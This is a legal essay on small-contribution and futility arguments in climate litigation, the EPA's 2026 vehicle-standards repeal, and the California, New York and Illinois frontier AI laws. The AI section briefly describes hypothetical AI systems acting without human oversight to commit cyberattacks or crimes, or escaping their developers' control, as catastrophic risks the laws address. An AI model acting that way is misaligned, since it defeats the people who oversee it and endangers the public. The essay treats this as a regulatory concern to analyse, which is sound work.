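The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Norway had not breached Article 8 (Heri and Jamali, 2025, *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*). Norway had put off part of the study until a company applied to start production, and the court accepted this because the government could still refuse permission then. The court's *Judgment concerning Norway* (2025) requires the state to carry out a timely and comprehensive study in good faith, using the best available science. The study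 must include emissions from burning the fuel in other countries. Montana's legislature had told its own agencies to ignore such emissions a few months earlier.

That is a duty to find out and disclose an oil field's emissions. A government could quantify them, call them a tiny fraction of the world total and still approve the field. The ruling doesn't say how large the emissions would have to be before a state must refuse.

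The Hague District Court went further in January 2026, in a case brought by Greenpeace and eight residents of Bonaire, a low-lying Dutch island in the Caribbean. Clifford Chance's *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights* (2026) reports that the court found breaches of Article 8 and of Article 14, which forbids discrimination. The court ordered the state to put absolute emission targets for the whole economy into law, with interim targets up to 2050, and to carry out a climate adaptation plan for Bonaire by 2030. An absolute target limits the tonnes emitted, whereas a relative one might allow emissions to grow with the economy.

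Unlike the judges in Urgenda, this court did not specify a percentage for emissions cuts. No international statement gave it a figure as widely accepted as the old range of 25% to 40%, and a court that picks its own number can be accused of governing. Without a required percentage, the state could pass a weak target and force the residents to sue again.

The order on adaptation does not raise the small-share problem, because a sea wall protects Bonaire whatever other countries emit, and the Netherlands controls whether to build one. According to ELAW's *Trailblazing Bonaire Climate Case*, the court found that the state had, without adequate justification, treated the islanders differently from people in the European Netherlands when it took adaptation measures. Residents of a flood-prone town would find it much easier to show that a missing sea wall caused their flood than that a missing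 emissions target did.

### Why the claimants lost in Australia

Australian judges have asked whether the government's conduct makes a difference to the harm. In Sharma (2022), eight teenagers tried to stop the environment minister from approving a coal mine extension in New South Wales. Burning the extra coal would release about 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which, on the evidence at trial, would warm the world by about one eighteen-thousandth of a degree.

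The trial judge held in 2021 that the minister owed Australian children a duty to take reasonable care not to injure them. He thought even a tiny amount of extra warming might help push the climate past a tipping point, and that a very small chance of catastrophe was enough to support the duty. This is the earlier threshold calculation, in which the expected harm is H × c/W. The minister approved the mine anyway, reasoning that without it customers would burn similar coal from elsewhere and total emissions would be no lower.

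Three appeal judges unanimously overturned the duty, each for his own reasons. Chief Justice Allsop thought the matter belonged to elected politicians. He also thought liability for every future injury to a young Australian from heat, fire or flood was out of proportion to a tiny increase in risk. Justice Beach accepted that the harm was foreseeable but found the link between the minister and the children too indirect, and the number of possible claimants impossible to determine. Justice Wheelahan did not think anyone could foresee that this mine would cause an injury, in the sense "cause" has in negligence law.

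Pabai (2025) concerned all of Australia's emissions, a little over 1% of the world total. Pabai Pabai and Paul Kabai live on low islands in the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea, where the sea is eroding the land and flooding graves. They argued that the federal government should have based its emissions targets on the best available science.

In *Pabai v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2025), Justice Wigney accepted much of the islanders' account of the facts. He found that the government had paid scant attention to the science when it set its emissions targets before 2022. But he held that it owed the islanders no duty of care in negligence, because such targets are matters of high government policy. A&O Shearman's *Federal Court of Australia's decision Pabai v Commonwealth* explains that even if the government had owed a duty, it would have been entitled to consider the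 economic and social consequences of deep emissions cuts alongside the science. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2025) reports that the small size of Australia's contribution to climate change also counted against finding a breach.

On causation, the judge compared Australia's targets with the stricter ones the islanders wanted and concluded that the difference would have changed the global temperature by an almost immeasurable amount. In the words of DAC Beachcroft's *Pabai Pabai v Commonwealth of Australia*, the weak targets "could not be said to have materially contributed" to any increase. For illustration, if stricter targets had cut emissions by an extra 100 million tonnes a year for ten years, the world would be about 0.00045 °C cooler and the sea level around the islands would be almost the same.

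The Dutch judges asked whether the country was doing its part in a joint effort, which depends on its contribution and its means, while Justice Wigney in Australia asked about the marginal effect of the breach itself. The choice of legal ground explains some of this difference, but the first Dutch ruling also relied on tort law. The remedy Urgenda sought probably matters more. It asked for an order about future emissions and no money, as the Dutch appeal court noted in addressing one of the state's defences, whereas an Australian claimant in negligence must prove actual damage that the defendant caused.

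The Australian approach makes some sense for compensation, because it would be unfair to make Australia pay for the whole loss of an island that would have flooded anyway. But the test leaves the islanders with no one to sue, because the effect of a stricter target in almost any other country would also have been almost too small to measure. Proportional liability would solve this problem. A German appeal court came close to it in May 2025, in a case brought by a Peruvian farmer against the energy company RWE. The court accepted that a company responsible for less than half a per cent of industrial emissions could in principle owe a matching share of the cost of flood protection. It dismissed the claim because the farmer's house was very unlikely to flood in the next 30 years.

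Justice Wigney considered himself bound by existing law and suggested that a higher court or parliament would have to change it. He also rejected a separate claim about sea wall funding, again largely because public spending is a policy matter. So adaptation claims are easier to prove, but they can still fail if the court finds no duty.

### Shell and the other sellers

A company making the small-share argument can add that its competitors are ready to take over its customers. In 2021, in a case brought by the Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie, the Hague District Court ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45% by 2030, compared with 2019. The order included emissions from customers burning Shell's fuels, which make up about 95% of the total.

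The appeal court cancelled the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty of care to limit its emissions, partly because human rights influence Dutch tort law. It also agreed that companies which contribute to the problem can't leave it entirely to governments. But it found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which a single oil company should cut its emissions, and it noted that Shell was already well on the way to halving those from its own operations.

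The court gave a further reason for refusing to order cuts in customers' emissions. Shell resells a great deal of fuel from other producers. It could comply with the order by giving up part of that trade, but other sellers would then supply the same fuel to the same drivers. Milieudefensie had not shown that the order would reduce global emissions, so it lacked a sufficient interest in it.

The court used the displacement argument more carefully than the state had in Urgenda, because it identified how the replacement would happen, and there was every reason to expect it. People do not drive less because a filling station changes brand. The reasoning is weaker for oil that Shell extracts itself. If Shell left that oil in the ground, others would probably replace only some of it, since a smaller supply tends to raise the price and reduce consumption. The court recognised a difference and remarked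 that investment in new oil and gas fields could conflict with the Paris climate goals.

The burden of proof also shifted from the defendant to the claimant. The Dutch state, as defendant, had to show that companies would leave, but it offered no evidence. In the case against Shell, the claimant Milieudefensie was unable to prove, as it had to, that Shell's customers would not buy from other suppliers instead.

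| Ruling | Duty | Causation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgenda (2019) | Yes, to do the country's part | Every cut helps, even if nobody can measure it | 25% cut by the end of 2020 |
| Neubauer (2021) | Yes, under the constitution | The future restrictions would be Germany's own | Legislate for the years after 2030 |
| Canadian carbon pricing (2021) | Not at issue | Each province's emissions harm the others | Federal law stands |
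| Sharma (2022) | No | Judges divided on whether injury was foreseeable | None |
| KlimaSeniorinnen (2024) | Yes, under Article 8 | A real prospect of mitigating the harm is enough | Switzerland chooses the measures |
| Shell (2024) | Yes, for the company | Other sellers would replace its resold fuel | 45% order cancelled |
| Pabai (2025) | No | Stricter targets would have had an almost immeasurable effect | None |
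| International Court of Justice (2025) | Yes, due diligence | Needed for compensation, not for breach | None; the opinion is advisory |
| Greenpeace Nordic (2025) | Yes, to study the effects in time | Not decided | None; no violation |
| Bonaire (2026) | Yes, on emissions and adaptation | No damages at stake | Absolute targets and an adaptation plan |

Milieudefensie took the Shell case to the Dutch Supreme Court in 2025. The Torres Strait islanders have also appealed, and both sides in their case filed written arguments in mid-2026. The Commonwealth of Australia (2026) told the appeal judges that a responsible nation "should do what it can" to reduce emissions, and denied only that anyone can sue it for failing to do so.

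## The EPA's repeal of its vehicle standards as futile, 2025 to 2026

The Australian government accepts that a country with little more than 1% of world emissions should do what it can. American vehicles produced about 4% by the EPA's 2009 count, but the agency has since decided that regulating them is pointless. In a final rule of 18 February 2026, the EPA rescinded its endangerment finding and repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for new cars and trucks. The repeal took effect on 20 April.

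The agency gave three reasons for the repeal. First, it read the Clean Air Act as covering only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, as smog does. Second, it relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. Third, it argued in section V.C of the rule that the standards were futile because even ending all emissions from American vehicles would hardly affect the climate.

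When the EPA proposed the repeal in August 2025, it also argued that climate science was too unreliable to support the 2009 finding. It relied largely on the Department of Energy report that called the effect of American cars too small to measure. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *Eliminating the Foundation*, an analysis for Harvard Law School's environmental law programme, write that 85 climate scientists rebutted that report. A federal court also found that the department had broken the law on advisory committees when it formed the group that wrote it. The EPA left its argument about unreliable science out of the final rule. To argue futility, it used ordinary climate models, which it accepted as correct only for that purpose.

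### What the models show

The EPA first estimated how much American road vehicles would emit, leaving out emissions from refineries, power stations and coolant leaks from air conditioners. It then took a standard mid-range scenario for world emissions, subtracted the vehicles' emissions, and compared the projected climate with and without them.

It modeled temperature with FaIR, a simplified climate model that tracks how long each gas stays in the air, how much heat the gases trap and how fast the oceans absorb that heat. It fed the temperatures into BRICK, a sea-level model that adds up the effects of melting glaciers and ice sheets, changes in water stored on land, and the expansion of seawater as it warms.

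In the scenario, the world warms by another 0.53 °C between 2027 and 2050, and by 1.28 °C between 2027 and 2100. Sea level rises by 12.4 cm and 69.5 cm over the same periods. The EPA modelled an end to all emissions from American vehicles, new and old. It then halved the result as a rough illustration of what standards might achieve. Dividing each effect by the projected rise gives the shares in this table:

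| | Avoided by 2050 | Share of rise since 2027 | Avoided by 2100 | Share of rise since 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, all vehicle emissions ended | 0.013 °C | 2.5% | 0.037 °C | 2.9% |
| Temperature, vehicle emissions halved | 0.007 °C | 1.3% | 0.019 °C | 1.5% |
| Sea level, all vehicle emissions ended | 0.09 cm | 0.7% | 1.4 cm | 2.0% |
| Sea level, vehicle emissions halved | 0.05 cm | 0.4% | 0.7 cm | 1.0% |

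The EPA's temperature results look reasonable. At the IPCC's rate of warming per tonne, 0.037 °C corresponds to about 82 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 1.1 billion tonnes a year until 2100, a believable amount for the American fleet. Some commenters on the proposal used a different model, and the EPA found their results similar to its own.

The EPA thinks that even assuming a 50% cut in vehicle emissions overestimates what its standards could achieve. Its strictest standards, from 2024, would have halved emissions from new cars by model year 2032, but replacing the whole fleet takes more than 20 years.

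### About one per cent

The EPA describes the effect of halving emissions as "approximately one percent" of the projected change in temperature. The table gives 1.3% and 1.5%, so the agency rounded in its own favour. Elsewhere in the rule, the EPA says the effects on both temperature and sea level are less than 1%. For temperature, that would be true only as a share of all warming since the 19th century, and no new rule can prevent most of that warming because it has already happened.

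At one point the agency also gives 0.013 °C as the effect by 2100 of ending all vehicle emissions, but that is its figure for 2050. It was comparing the effect with the uncertainty in measuring the world's average temperature for a year, about ±0.05 °C. The correct figure, 0.037 °C, is still below that, but the top of the model's range, 0.054 °C, is above it. The agency made the same claim about sea level without citing a margin of error.

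These slips matter because the EPA went beyond saying that the effect was small. It argued that courts and regulators consistently treat effects of one per cent as trivial, which gives judges reason to check whether the effect really is one per cent.

The percentage also depends on what the agency measures. By the EPA's own figures, American vehicles would account for 7% of the rise in carbon dioxide in the air between 2027 and 2100, 3% of the rise in temperature and 2% of the rise in sea level. The EPA chose temperature and sea level because the statute is about health and welfare rather than emissions. That is a fair reading, but the agency admits that they are only "imperfect proxies" for harm to people, and it did not estimate the deaths or damage the standards would prevent. It also relied on central estimates, although the top of the range for sea level in 2100 is 4.77 cm, more than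 three times the central figure, and rare bad outcomes may cause much of the damage.

The EPA's estimate of the standards' effect has not shrunk since it first adopted them. In 2010 it projected that they would make the world 0.006 to 0.015 °C cooler in 2100. It now estimates that halving emissions would have an effect of 0.019 °C, with a range of 0.012 to 0.027 °C. The agency has changed its mind about whether that much cooling is worth having. Under State Farm it may do so if it gives good reasons. Its reason is that in its earlier rules it counted tonnes of emissions without asking whether the cuts would materially protect anyone. As with the imaginary cement rule, a court should largely defer to the estimate but decide for itself whether the Clean Air Act requires a larger effect.

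### Do the vehicles "contribute"?

The EPA makes two separate legal arguments from futility. The first is about the wording of section 202(a)(1), which applies to emissions that "cause, or contribute to" dangerous air pollution. The agency reasons that emissions do not contribute to the danger if eliminating them would not materially change it.

This defines a source's contribution by the marginal effect of removing it. For carbon dioxide, the contribution and the marginal effect are almost the same, so the argument depends entirely on whether 2.9% of future warming is too small to count as a contribution. The section does not say "significantly", but the EPA accepted in 2009 that a trivial contribution would not be enough, so the idea of a minimum predates the repeal.

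The figure for halving emissions is irrelevant to this argument. If a factory causes 30% of the pollution in a river, its contribution is 30% even if the best available filter would remove only a tenth of its waste. The EPA reaches "approximately one percent" only by combining the vehicles' share with the strength of the rule.

The agency's better reason for reducing the share is that the section covers only new vehicles, whereas the 2009 finding counted the entire fleet. Chief Justice Roberts made the same objection in his Massachusetts dissent. But nearly every vehicle on the road in 2060 will have been sold new after 2027, so the whole fleet is a sensible measure over the period the EPA modelled.

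The EPA also faults the 2009 finding for comparing one year's vehicle emissions with a danger caused by gases that accumulate over centuries. The criticism is fair, but the new modelling corrects the mismatch by following emissions to 2100, and the vehicles' share is still not negligible.

The agency warns that without a test of this kind its power would have no limit, and that it might have to regulate even water vapour, a greenhouse gas that vehicles also emit. This worry seems exaggerated. Water vapour from exhaust pipes soon falls as rain, and the amount the air can hold depends mainly on its temperature, so vehicles add almost nothing to the total and the word "contribute" already excludes these emissions.

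Finally, the EPA argues that vehicle standards for the pollutants that cause smog and soot, unlike those for greenhouse gases, protect people whatever other countries do. But standards for carbon dioxide do too, as the Supreme Court noted in Massachusetts. The difference is that the benefit of cleaner air is larger and stays near the road, while the benefit of less carbon dioxide is spread across the world. The agency also notes that transport produces less than 10% of the country's fine particles, so it evidently doesn't think a source has to cause most of a problem to be worth regulating.

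### From ignoring trifles to lacking power

The EPA also relies on the de minimis doctrine to support a minimum contribution, quoting Alabama Power v. Costle (1979). The Clean Air Act required factories to get a permit before making changes that increased their emissions. The D.C. Circuit let the EPA exempt very small increases, because agencies have an implied power to overlook matters where regulation would "yield a gain of trivial or no value".

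The same judges limited that power. An agency can't use it merely because it thinks a rule that serves the statute's purpose costs too much. It can weigh costs against benefits only if the particular statute authorizes it to. It also has the burden of showing that the matter is trivial. In the later *Waterkeeper* decision, the judges took the same approach and distinguished a small benefit from none.

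The Clean Air Act requires each state to prevent pollution that contributes "significantly" to another state's failure to meet national air quality standards. The EPA exempted any state whose pollution amounted to less than 1% of the relevant standard in every downwind state. In EPA v. EME Homer City Generation (2014), the Supreme Court upheld this method, and added that the agency could not force a state to cut its contribution below that threshold.

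This is the best precedent for the idea that a small contribution limits an agency's power, but it has two weaknesses as support for the repeal. First, the limit came from the word "significantly" and from a threshold the agency had set itself, and section 202(a)(1) contains neither. Second, the EPA compared each state's whole contribution, before any new controls, with the threshold. The nearest equivalent for American vehicles is 2.5% to 2.9% of future warming, which is above the one per cent threshold.

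Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA (UARG, 2014) fits the agency's argument even less well. The Supreme Court held that the EPA could require factories that needed a permit for other pollutants to control their greenhouse gases too, and could exempt those emitting only a trivial amount. The agency had used a threshold of 75,000 tons a year, which the Court neither approved nor rejected. A factory at that threshold emits about 0.0002% of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide. If emissions were trivial whenever they had no material effect on the global climate, practically every factory would be exempt, and the Court would have had no reason to uphold the requirement.

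The EPA also cites a trademark case in which 2% of consumers were confused, a class action in which 5% to 6% of the members were uninjured, and a food labelling dispute with a 10% threshold. A confusion rate of 2% may show that a brand name is harmless, but these percentages have little bearing on climate change, because 2% of the damage from global warming is still a very large amount.

Alabama Power let an agency do less than its statute literally required. The EPA now uses the same doctrine to argue that it may not regulate at all. The argument has a logical basis, since if "contribute" does not cover trifles, it gives the agency neither a duty nor a power to regulate them. But courts developed the doctrine because Congress would not want officials to waste effort on pointless tasks, and that does not imply that Congress would forbid them to make a small improvement.

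After an election, an agency that merely declined to regulate a small source can reverse that decision, but one that lacks the power to regulate has to wait for Congress to grant it. Kranz and colleagues think the EPA presented its interpretation as the single best reading of the statute to prevent a future administration from regulating greenhouse gases.

### Costs without a sum

The EPA's second argument is that even if the 2009 finding was lawful, keeping the standards would be unreasonable, because their costs are "certain and immense" while their value to health and welfare is uncertain and trivial. It relies on Michigan v. EPA, in which the Supreme Court required the agency to consider cost before regulating toxic emissions from power stations.

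This argument is more modest because it does not require a new meaning for "contribute" and treats futility as a reason for a policy choice, where agencies have the most freedom. But if the finding stands, the EPA still has a duty to set standards, and the high cost of one standard would normally be a reason to adopt a cheaper one. The Act also requires the EPA to consider cost when setting standards, which suggests that Congress expected some standards to exist.

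The EPA also compares a large cost with a small change in temperature without putting them in a common unit, and it says very little about either. It states that none of its legal reasons relies on the formal cost-benefit study that accompanied the rule. It criticises its earlier rules for focusing on tonnes of emissions and trying to put a dollar value on them.

A rough estimate shows why the unit matters, and why an effect of 1.5% can be too large to dismiss without doing the calculation. Halving 1.1 billion tonnes of emissions a year would avoid 550 million tonnes, worth $44 billion a year worldwide at Garcia-Gibson's low-end figure of $80 of harm per tonne. At that rate, without discounting, the avoided harm would match the EPA's own estimate of the total savings from repeal, about $769 billion, in about 18 years. The comparison does not prove that the standards were worthwhile, because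 they would take decades to halve emissions and most of the benefit would go to people outside the United States.

### The earlier rulings

Massachusetts v. EPA and Coalition for Responsible Regulation are the main obstacles to both arguments. The EPA says the Supreme Court decided in Massachusetts only that greenhouse gases fit the Act's definition of an "air pollutant", and left open whether they contribute to dangerous "air pollution". It calls its futility finding "different in kind" from the arguments in both earlier cases, which it says were about costs, benefits and the most efficient way to regulate. It now claims that the statute itself requires standards to be capable of a material effect.

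This is partly right about Massachusetts v. EPA. The EPA's objection in 2003 to a piecemeal approach was mostly a preference for other policies. The Supreme Court wrote that small steps count, and that American vehicles make a "meaningful contribution", when it was deciding whether the state could sue. It did not directly interpret the word "contribute" in section 202(a)(1).

It is a poor description of Coalition for Responsible Regulation. The challengers in that case made almost exactly the argument that the EPA makes now, and the D.C. Circuit rejected it because the duty to set standards does not depend on any particular level of mitigation. A later panel of that court must follow the decision unless it finds a real difference between the cases, though the full court or the Supreme Court could overrule it. The EPA's best chance of distinguishing the case is the judges' further remark that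 the 2010 standards would achieve meaningful mitigation. This is because the judges considered only the tonnes of emissions avoided and did not discuss the effect on health.

Kranz and colleagues reply that the EPA has divided American emissions into small pieces and declared each piece too small to matter. They point out that the Supreme Court told the agency to ask a broad question, whether greenhouse gases cause or contribute to climate change, and that in 2024 the EPA itself wrote that every ton abated has benefits for centuries. The transport sector's share of world emissions has fallen since 2009, but they say the agency has not explained why a somewhat smaller share justifies ending the whole programme. They read the discussion of standing in Massachusetts slightly too broadly, as a general rejection of futility arguments, but their point about the agency's change of position does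 not depend on that reading.

Law professor Jonathan Adler also criticizes the EPA's rescission, although he shares the agency's view of what Congress meant in the Clean Air Act and argued for it in a brief for the libertarian Cato Institute. He argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* that the rescission is weak because the Supreme Court rejected that view in 2007 and rarely reconsiders its interpretations of statutes. He adds that Loper Bright does not help the agency, because Chief Justice Roberts wrote in that decision that earlier rulings on what statutes mean still stand. Adler does not discuss futility by name, and says only that the EPA's alternative arguments are no more persuasive.

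He also thinks the EPA chose an unnecessarily risky route, because the endangerment finding did not prevent it from relaxing or even rescinding the vehicle standards. In American Electric Power v. Connecticut, the Supreme Court rejected the states' suit against power companies because Congress had given the EPA the job of regulating greenhouse gas emissions. If the Court now held that the Clean Air Act does not cover greenhouse gases, that reason would no longer apply, and such suits could return to federal court.

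The two futility arguments have different consequences. A ruling that vehicle emissions fall outside the statute could encourage lawsuits against emitters, but a ruling that the standards were merely too expensive for what they achieve would leave the EPA with authority over those emissions, and American Electric Power would probably remain good law.

### The supporters' case

Two Republican senators filed a brief supporting the EPA on 13 April 2026, *Brief of Senators Ted Cruz and Cynthia Lummis as Amici Curiae* (Cruz and Lummis, 2026), which is almost entirely about the major questions doctrine. They argue that the standards pushed the country from petrol cars to electric ones without Congress's approval, and note that a 2009 greenhouse gas bill passed the House but never received a Senate vote. They cite the EPA's estimates that repeal would save $769 billion, and up to $2,420 per vehicle.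 The $769 billion is nearly double the $430 billion cost of the student loan forgiveness that the Supreme Court struck down in 2023 for lack of clear authorisation.

The senators devote one paragraph to futility, which they introduce by doubting whether the benefits matter. They quote an effect on sea level of 0.005 cm by 2050 from an earlier page of the rule. Section V.C gives 0.05 cm, ten times as much, which is the figure consistent with the model's results.

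The senators' emphasis on the major questions doctrine makes legal sense. Under that doctrine, a court asks how much power the agency is claiming, so the senators can win even if the standards would do a great deal of good. The court also doesn't have to decide when a contribution is too small to count. The difficulty is that the Supreme Court considered a similar objection in Massachusetts and was untroubled by it.

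### Power stations next

In June 2025 the EPA also proposed to repeal its greenhouse gas limits for power stations that burn fossil fuels, arguing that their emissions "do not contribute significantly to dangerous air pollution". Kranz and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the agency had not yet finalized the repeal. They expected it to also argue that it has no authority over these emissions.

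The statute's wording favours the EPA more here, because the section on power stations does require a significant contribution. But the two repeals show that the result depends on how an agency divides up emissions, since an agency that assesses vehicles and power stations separately can find each trivial. One commenter on the vehicle rule estimated that the power sector emits about as much as vehicles do. If so, ending emissions from both would avoid roughly 0.07 °C of warming by 2100, or nearly 6% of the projected total. That is above the margin of error that the EPA used to call the effect of vehicles unmeasurable.

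Methane from oil and gas wells raises the same problem, because the EPA regulates it under the same section as power stations. Kranz and colleagues think it would be hard for the agency to maintain that wells contribute significantly to climate change while vehicles do not contribute at all.

### The challenge in the D.C. Circuit

Seventeen health and environmental groups brought the main case against the repeal, American Public Health Association v. EPA, and the D.C. Circuit has combined it with five others. Cruz and Lummis list 25 states, the American Petroleum Institute, and associations of truck makers and corn growers as having asked to join on the EPA's side. According to Kranz and colleagues, industry had mostly not called for the rescission, and many companies worried that it would expose them to lawsuits and differing state rules.

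The challengers also complain that the EPA changed its analysis after the proposal. The EPA says it ran its own models to evaluate the comments it received, so nobody could comment on the results that now support the futility argument. Under the Clean Air Act, courts hear only objections that somebody raised during the comment period. Anyone whose objection arose later must first ask the agency to reconsider and show that the objection is of central relevance to the outcome.

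The modelling is central to the claim of futility. The EPA can answer that it had asked in its proposal whether the effect of regulation should matter, and that its results agree with those the commenters submitted. Courts generally allow an agency to respond to comments with new data that confirms what it proposed. Even if the challengers won on this point, the EPA could invite comments on the models and then adopt the same conclusion, so winning might only delay a ruling on futility.

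A motion was filed in July 2026 to hold the case in abeyance (suspend it). Judges denied a stay on 5 October. By then, no court had decided whether a standard that avoids 0.019 °C of warming is futile.

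## US state laws on frontier AI, 2025 to 2026

By December 2026 Congress had passed no statute on the safety of frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois had each passed one. These states face much the same objection as a state that regulates greenhouse gases. The danger to their residents may come from a model built anywhere, and many of the companies that bear the cost of complying are in other states.

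### What the three laws require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a less strict bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. New York followed with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, then amended it to match California's law more closely. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, enforcement starts in January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though its main duties begin a year later.

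The three laws share a template. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which train such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that these definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two states.

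A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

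This makes the harm easier to trace to its source than global warming. After an incident, investigators could in principle identify the model and the company that trained it. The definition also blocks one version of the small-share argument, because a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's would have given the same answer. It can disregard dangerous information that people could find elsewhere only if the other source is not an AI model of this general kind.

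Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify and address catastrophic risks and how they protect a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft. They must also publish a report with each new model, summarise for the state the risks from models they use internally, and report serious incidents. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the same core duties. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but they have to publish only basic information about each model.

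None of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk. A developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and must then follow them. Only Illinois requires an outside audit. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, including by following its own framework, but does not have to decide whether the model is safe.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
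|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern the people who would do such checks. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injuries. Certification would have been voluntary, so a developer in another state would have struggled to argue that it was a burden. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report misconduct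 by auditors.

### The burden on a developer in Texas

Suppose a company in Texas trains a frontier model, sells access to it throughout the country and sues Illinois over its framework and audit requirements. A developer in Chicago would have the same duties, so the law doesn't discriminate against out-of-state companies. The company has to show under the Pike test that the burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds the local benefits.

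If the paperwork and audit cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company just above the threshold and 0.025% for one with $20 billion. The pork producers in Ross alleged a cost increase of more than 9% and still lost. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo written for an industry group, concludes that challengers now need to show more than compliance costs. It argues that a law is most vulnerable if companies can't avoid it by leaving the state's market or making a separate version for that state, if they can't pass on the cost, or if the cost falls mainly on consumers elsewhere.

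The company's best argument is that it can't make a separate version. A farmer can keep some pigs in larger pens for California, but a developer generally trains one model and sells it everywhere. Any safeguard it adds during training to comply with Illinois law also affects customers in Ohio. But the company could withdraw from Illinois by blocking users there, and Arnold & Porter considers a Pike claim relatively unlikely to succeed when a company can separate markets in this way.

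Developers that publish their weights for anyone to download don't have that option. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that a ban on using such a model in New York would be trivially easy to evade, so its developer could be liable there even after prohibiting its use. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, and discussed the RAISE Act before it was amended. Their argument partly applies to Illinois too, since putting weights on a public website may count as making the model available in the state. But SB 315 defines deployment as something the developer does, so a developer should not be liable just because someone else runs a copy in Illinois.

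Perault and Ramaswamy worry most about start-ups, which have no legal department and would have to divert money from their products. The enacted laws largely address this concern by applying the framework and audit duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

Each new law also costs less if it copies an existing one, because a company that has written a framework for California can use most of it in New York and Illinois. But the benefit is smaller too. If California already makes the company publish its safety plan, a duty to publish the same plan in Illinois adds little, except as a backup in case California repeals its law or fails to enforce it. The main new benefit Illinois gets for the extra cost is the audit.

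### The benefit to people in Illinois

Let p be the chance each year that a frontier model causes a catastrophe in the United States, s the share of that chance that comes from developers the Illinois law covers, and f the fraction by which the law lowers their share. If a catastrophe would cost people in Illinois an amount L, the law's expected benefit to them each year is

p × s × f × L.

Suppose p, the annual chance of a catastrophe, is 1%, covered developers account for half of that risk, and the law reduces their half by 2%. The annual chance of a catastrophe is then lower by 1 in 10,000. If a catastrophe would cost the country $10 trillion, the national benefit is worth $1 billion a year. Illinois has about 4% of the country's people, so its share is around $40 million. If ten companies each pay $5 million to comply, the total cost is $50 million, which is more than the local benefit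 but not clearly excessive.

Now suppose p is 0.1% and the catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The national benefit is then $1 million a year and Illinois's share is $40,000, so the law costs more than 1,000 times what the state gains. These figures are invented, but nobody has reliable ones, so a judge can't easily call the burden clearly excessive without choosing between such guesses.

If the law prevents an attack on Chicago, people in Chicago benefit, and it doesn't matter to this calculation that the model was built in Texas. But most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere, and the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether that counts. Legislators have sometimes weakened their own case by emphasizing these wider benefits. *The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier, 2026), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, quotes the New York sponsor of the RAISE Act on the aim of keeping "everyone in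 the city, state, country, and world safe", whereas a lawyer defending the act would want to focus on its benefits to New Yorkers.

The value of f depends on the type of catastrophe. If a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon, better safeguards at large companies may only lead him to use the least guarded model that is capable enough. This is Hirshleifer's weakest-link case, and displacement could cancel most of the gain. But if the danger is that a company loses control of its own model, each company adds to the total risk. Greater care at one company then reduces the total even if its competitors do nothing, much as with carbon dioxide. A state that expects a Pike challenge should therefore give evidence about loss of control as well as misuse.

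The framework is a rather weak tool for either purpose, because a company can satisfy the law by publishing an unambitious one. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger rules, objects that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations. An industry lawyer could quote this as evidence that the law's benefit is small. Illinois handles this problem better than California, because its auditors will see unredacted documents.

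### Must the state show that its law works?

Pike refers to "putative", or supposed, benefits, and the challenger bears the burden of proof. Illinois would therefore not have to prove that its law lowers risk. Minnesota's ban on plastic milk containers survived the test even though a trial court had found that the ban would not achieve its aims.

But a challenger can sometimes win by proving that a safety law does not improve safety. In Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks. Almost every other state allowed straight mudguards, and Arkansas required them. The evidence showed that the curved guards were no safer and created new hazards. In Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways (1981), the Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot double trailers after the evidence showed that they were about as safe as the shorter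 trucks Iowa allowed.

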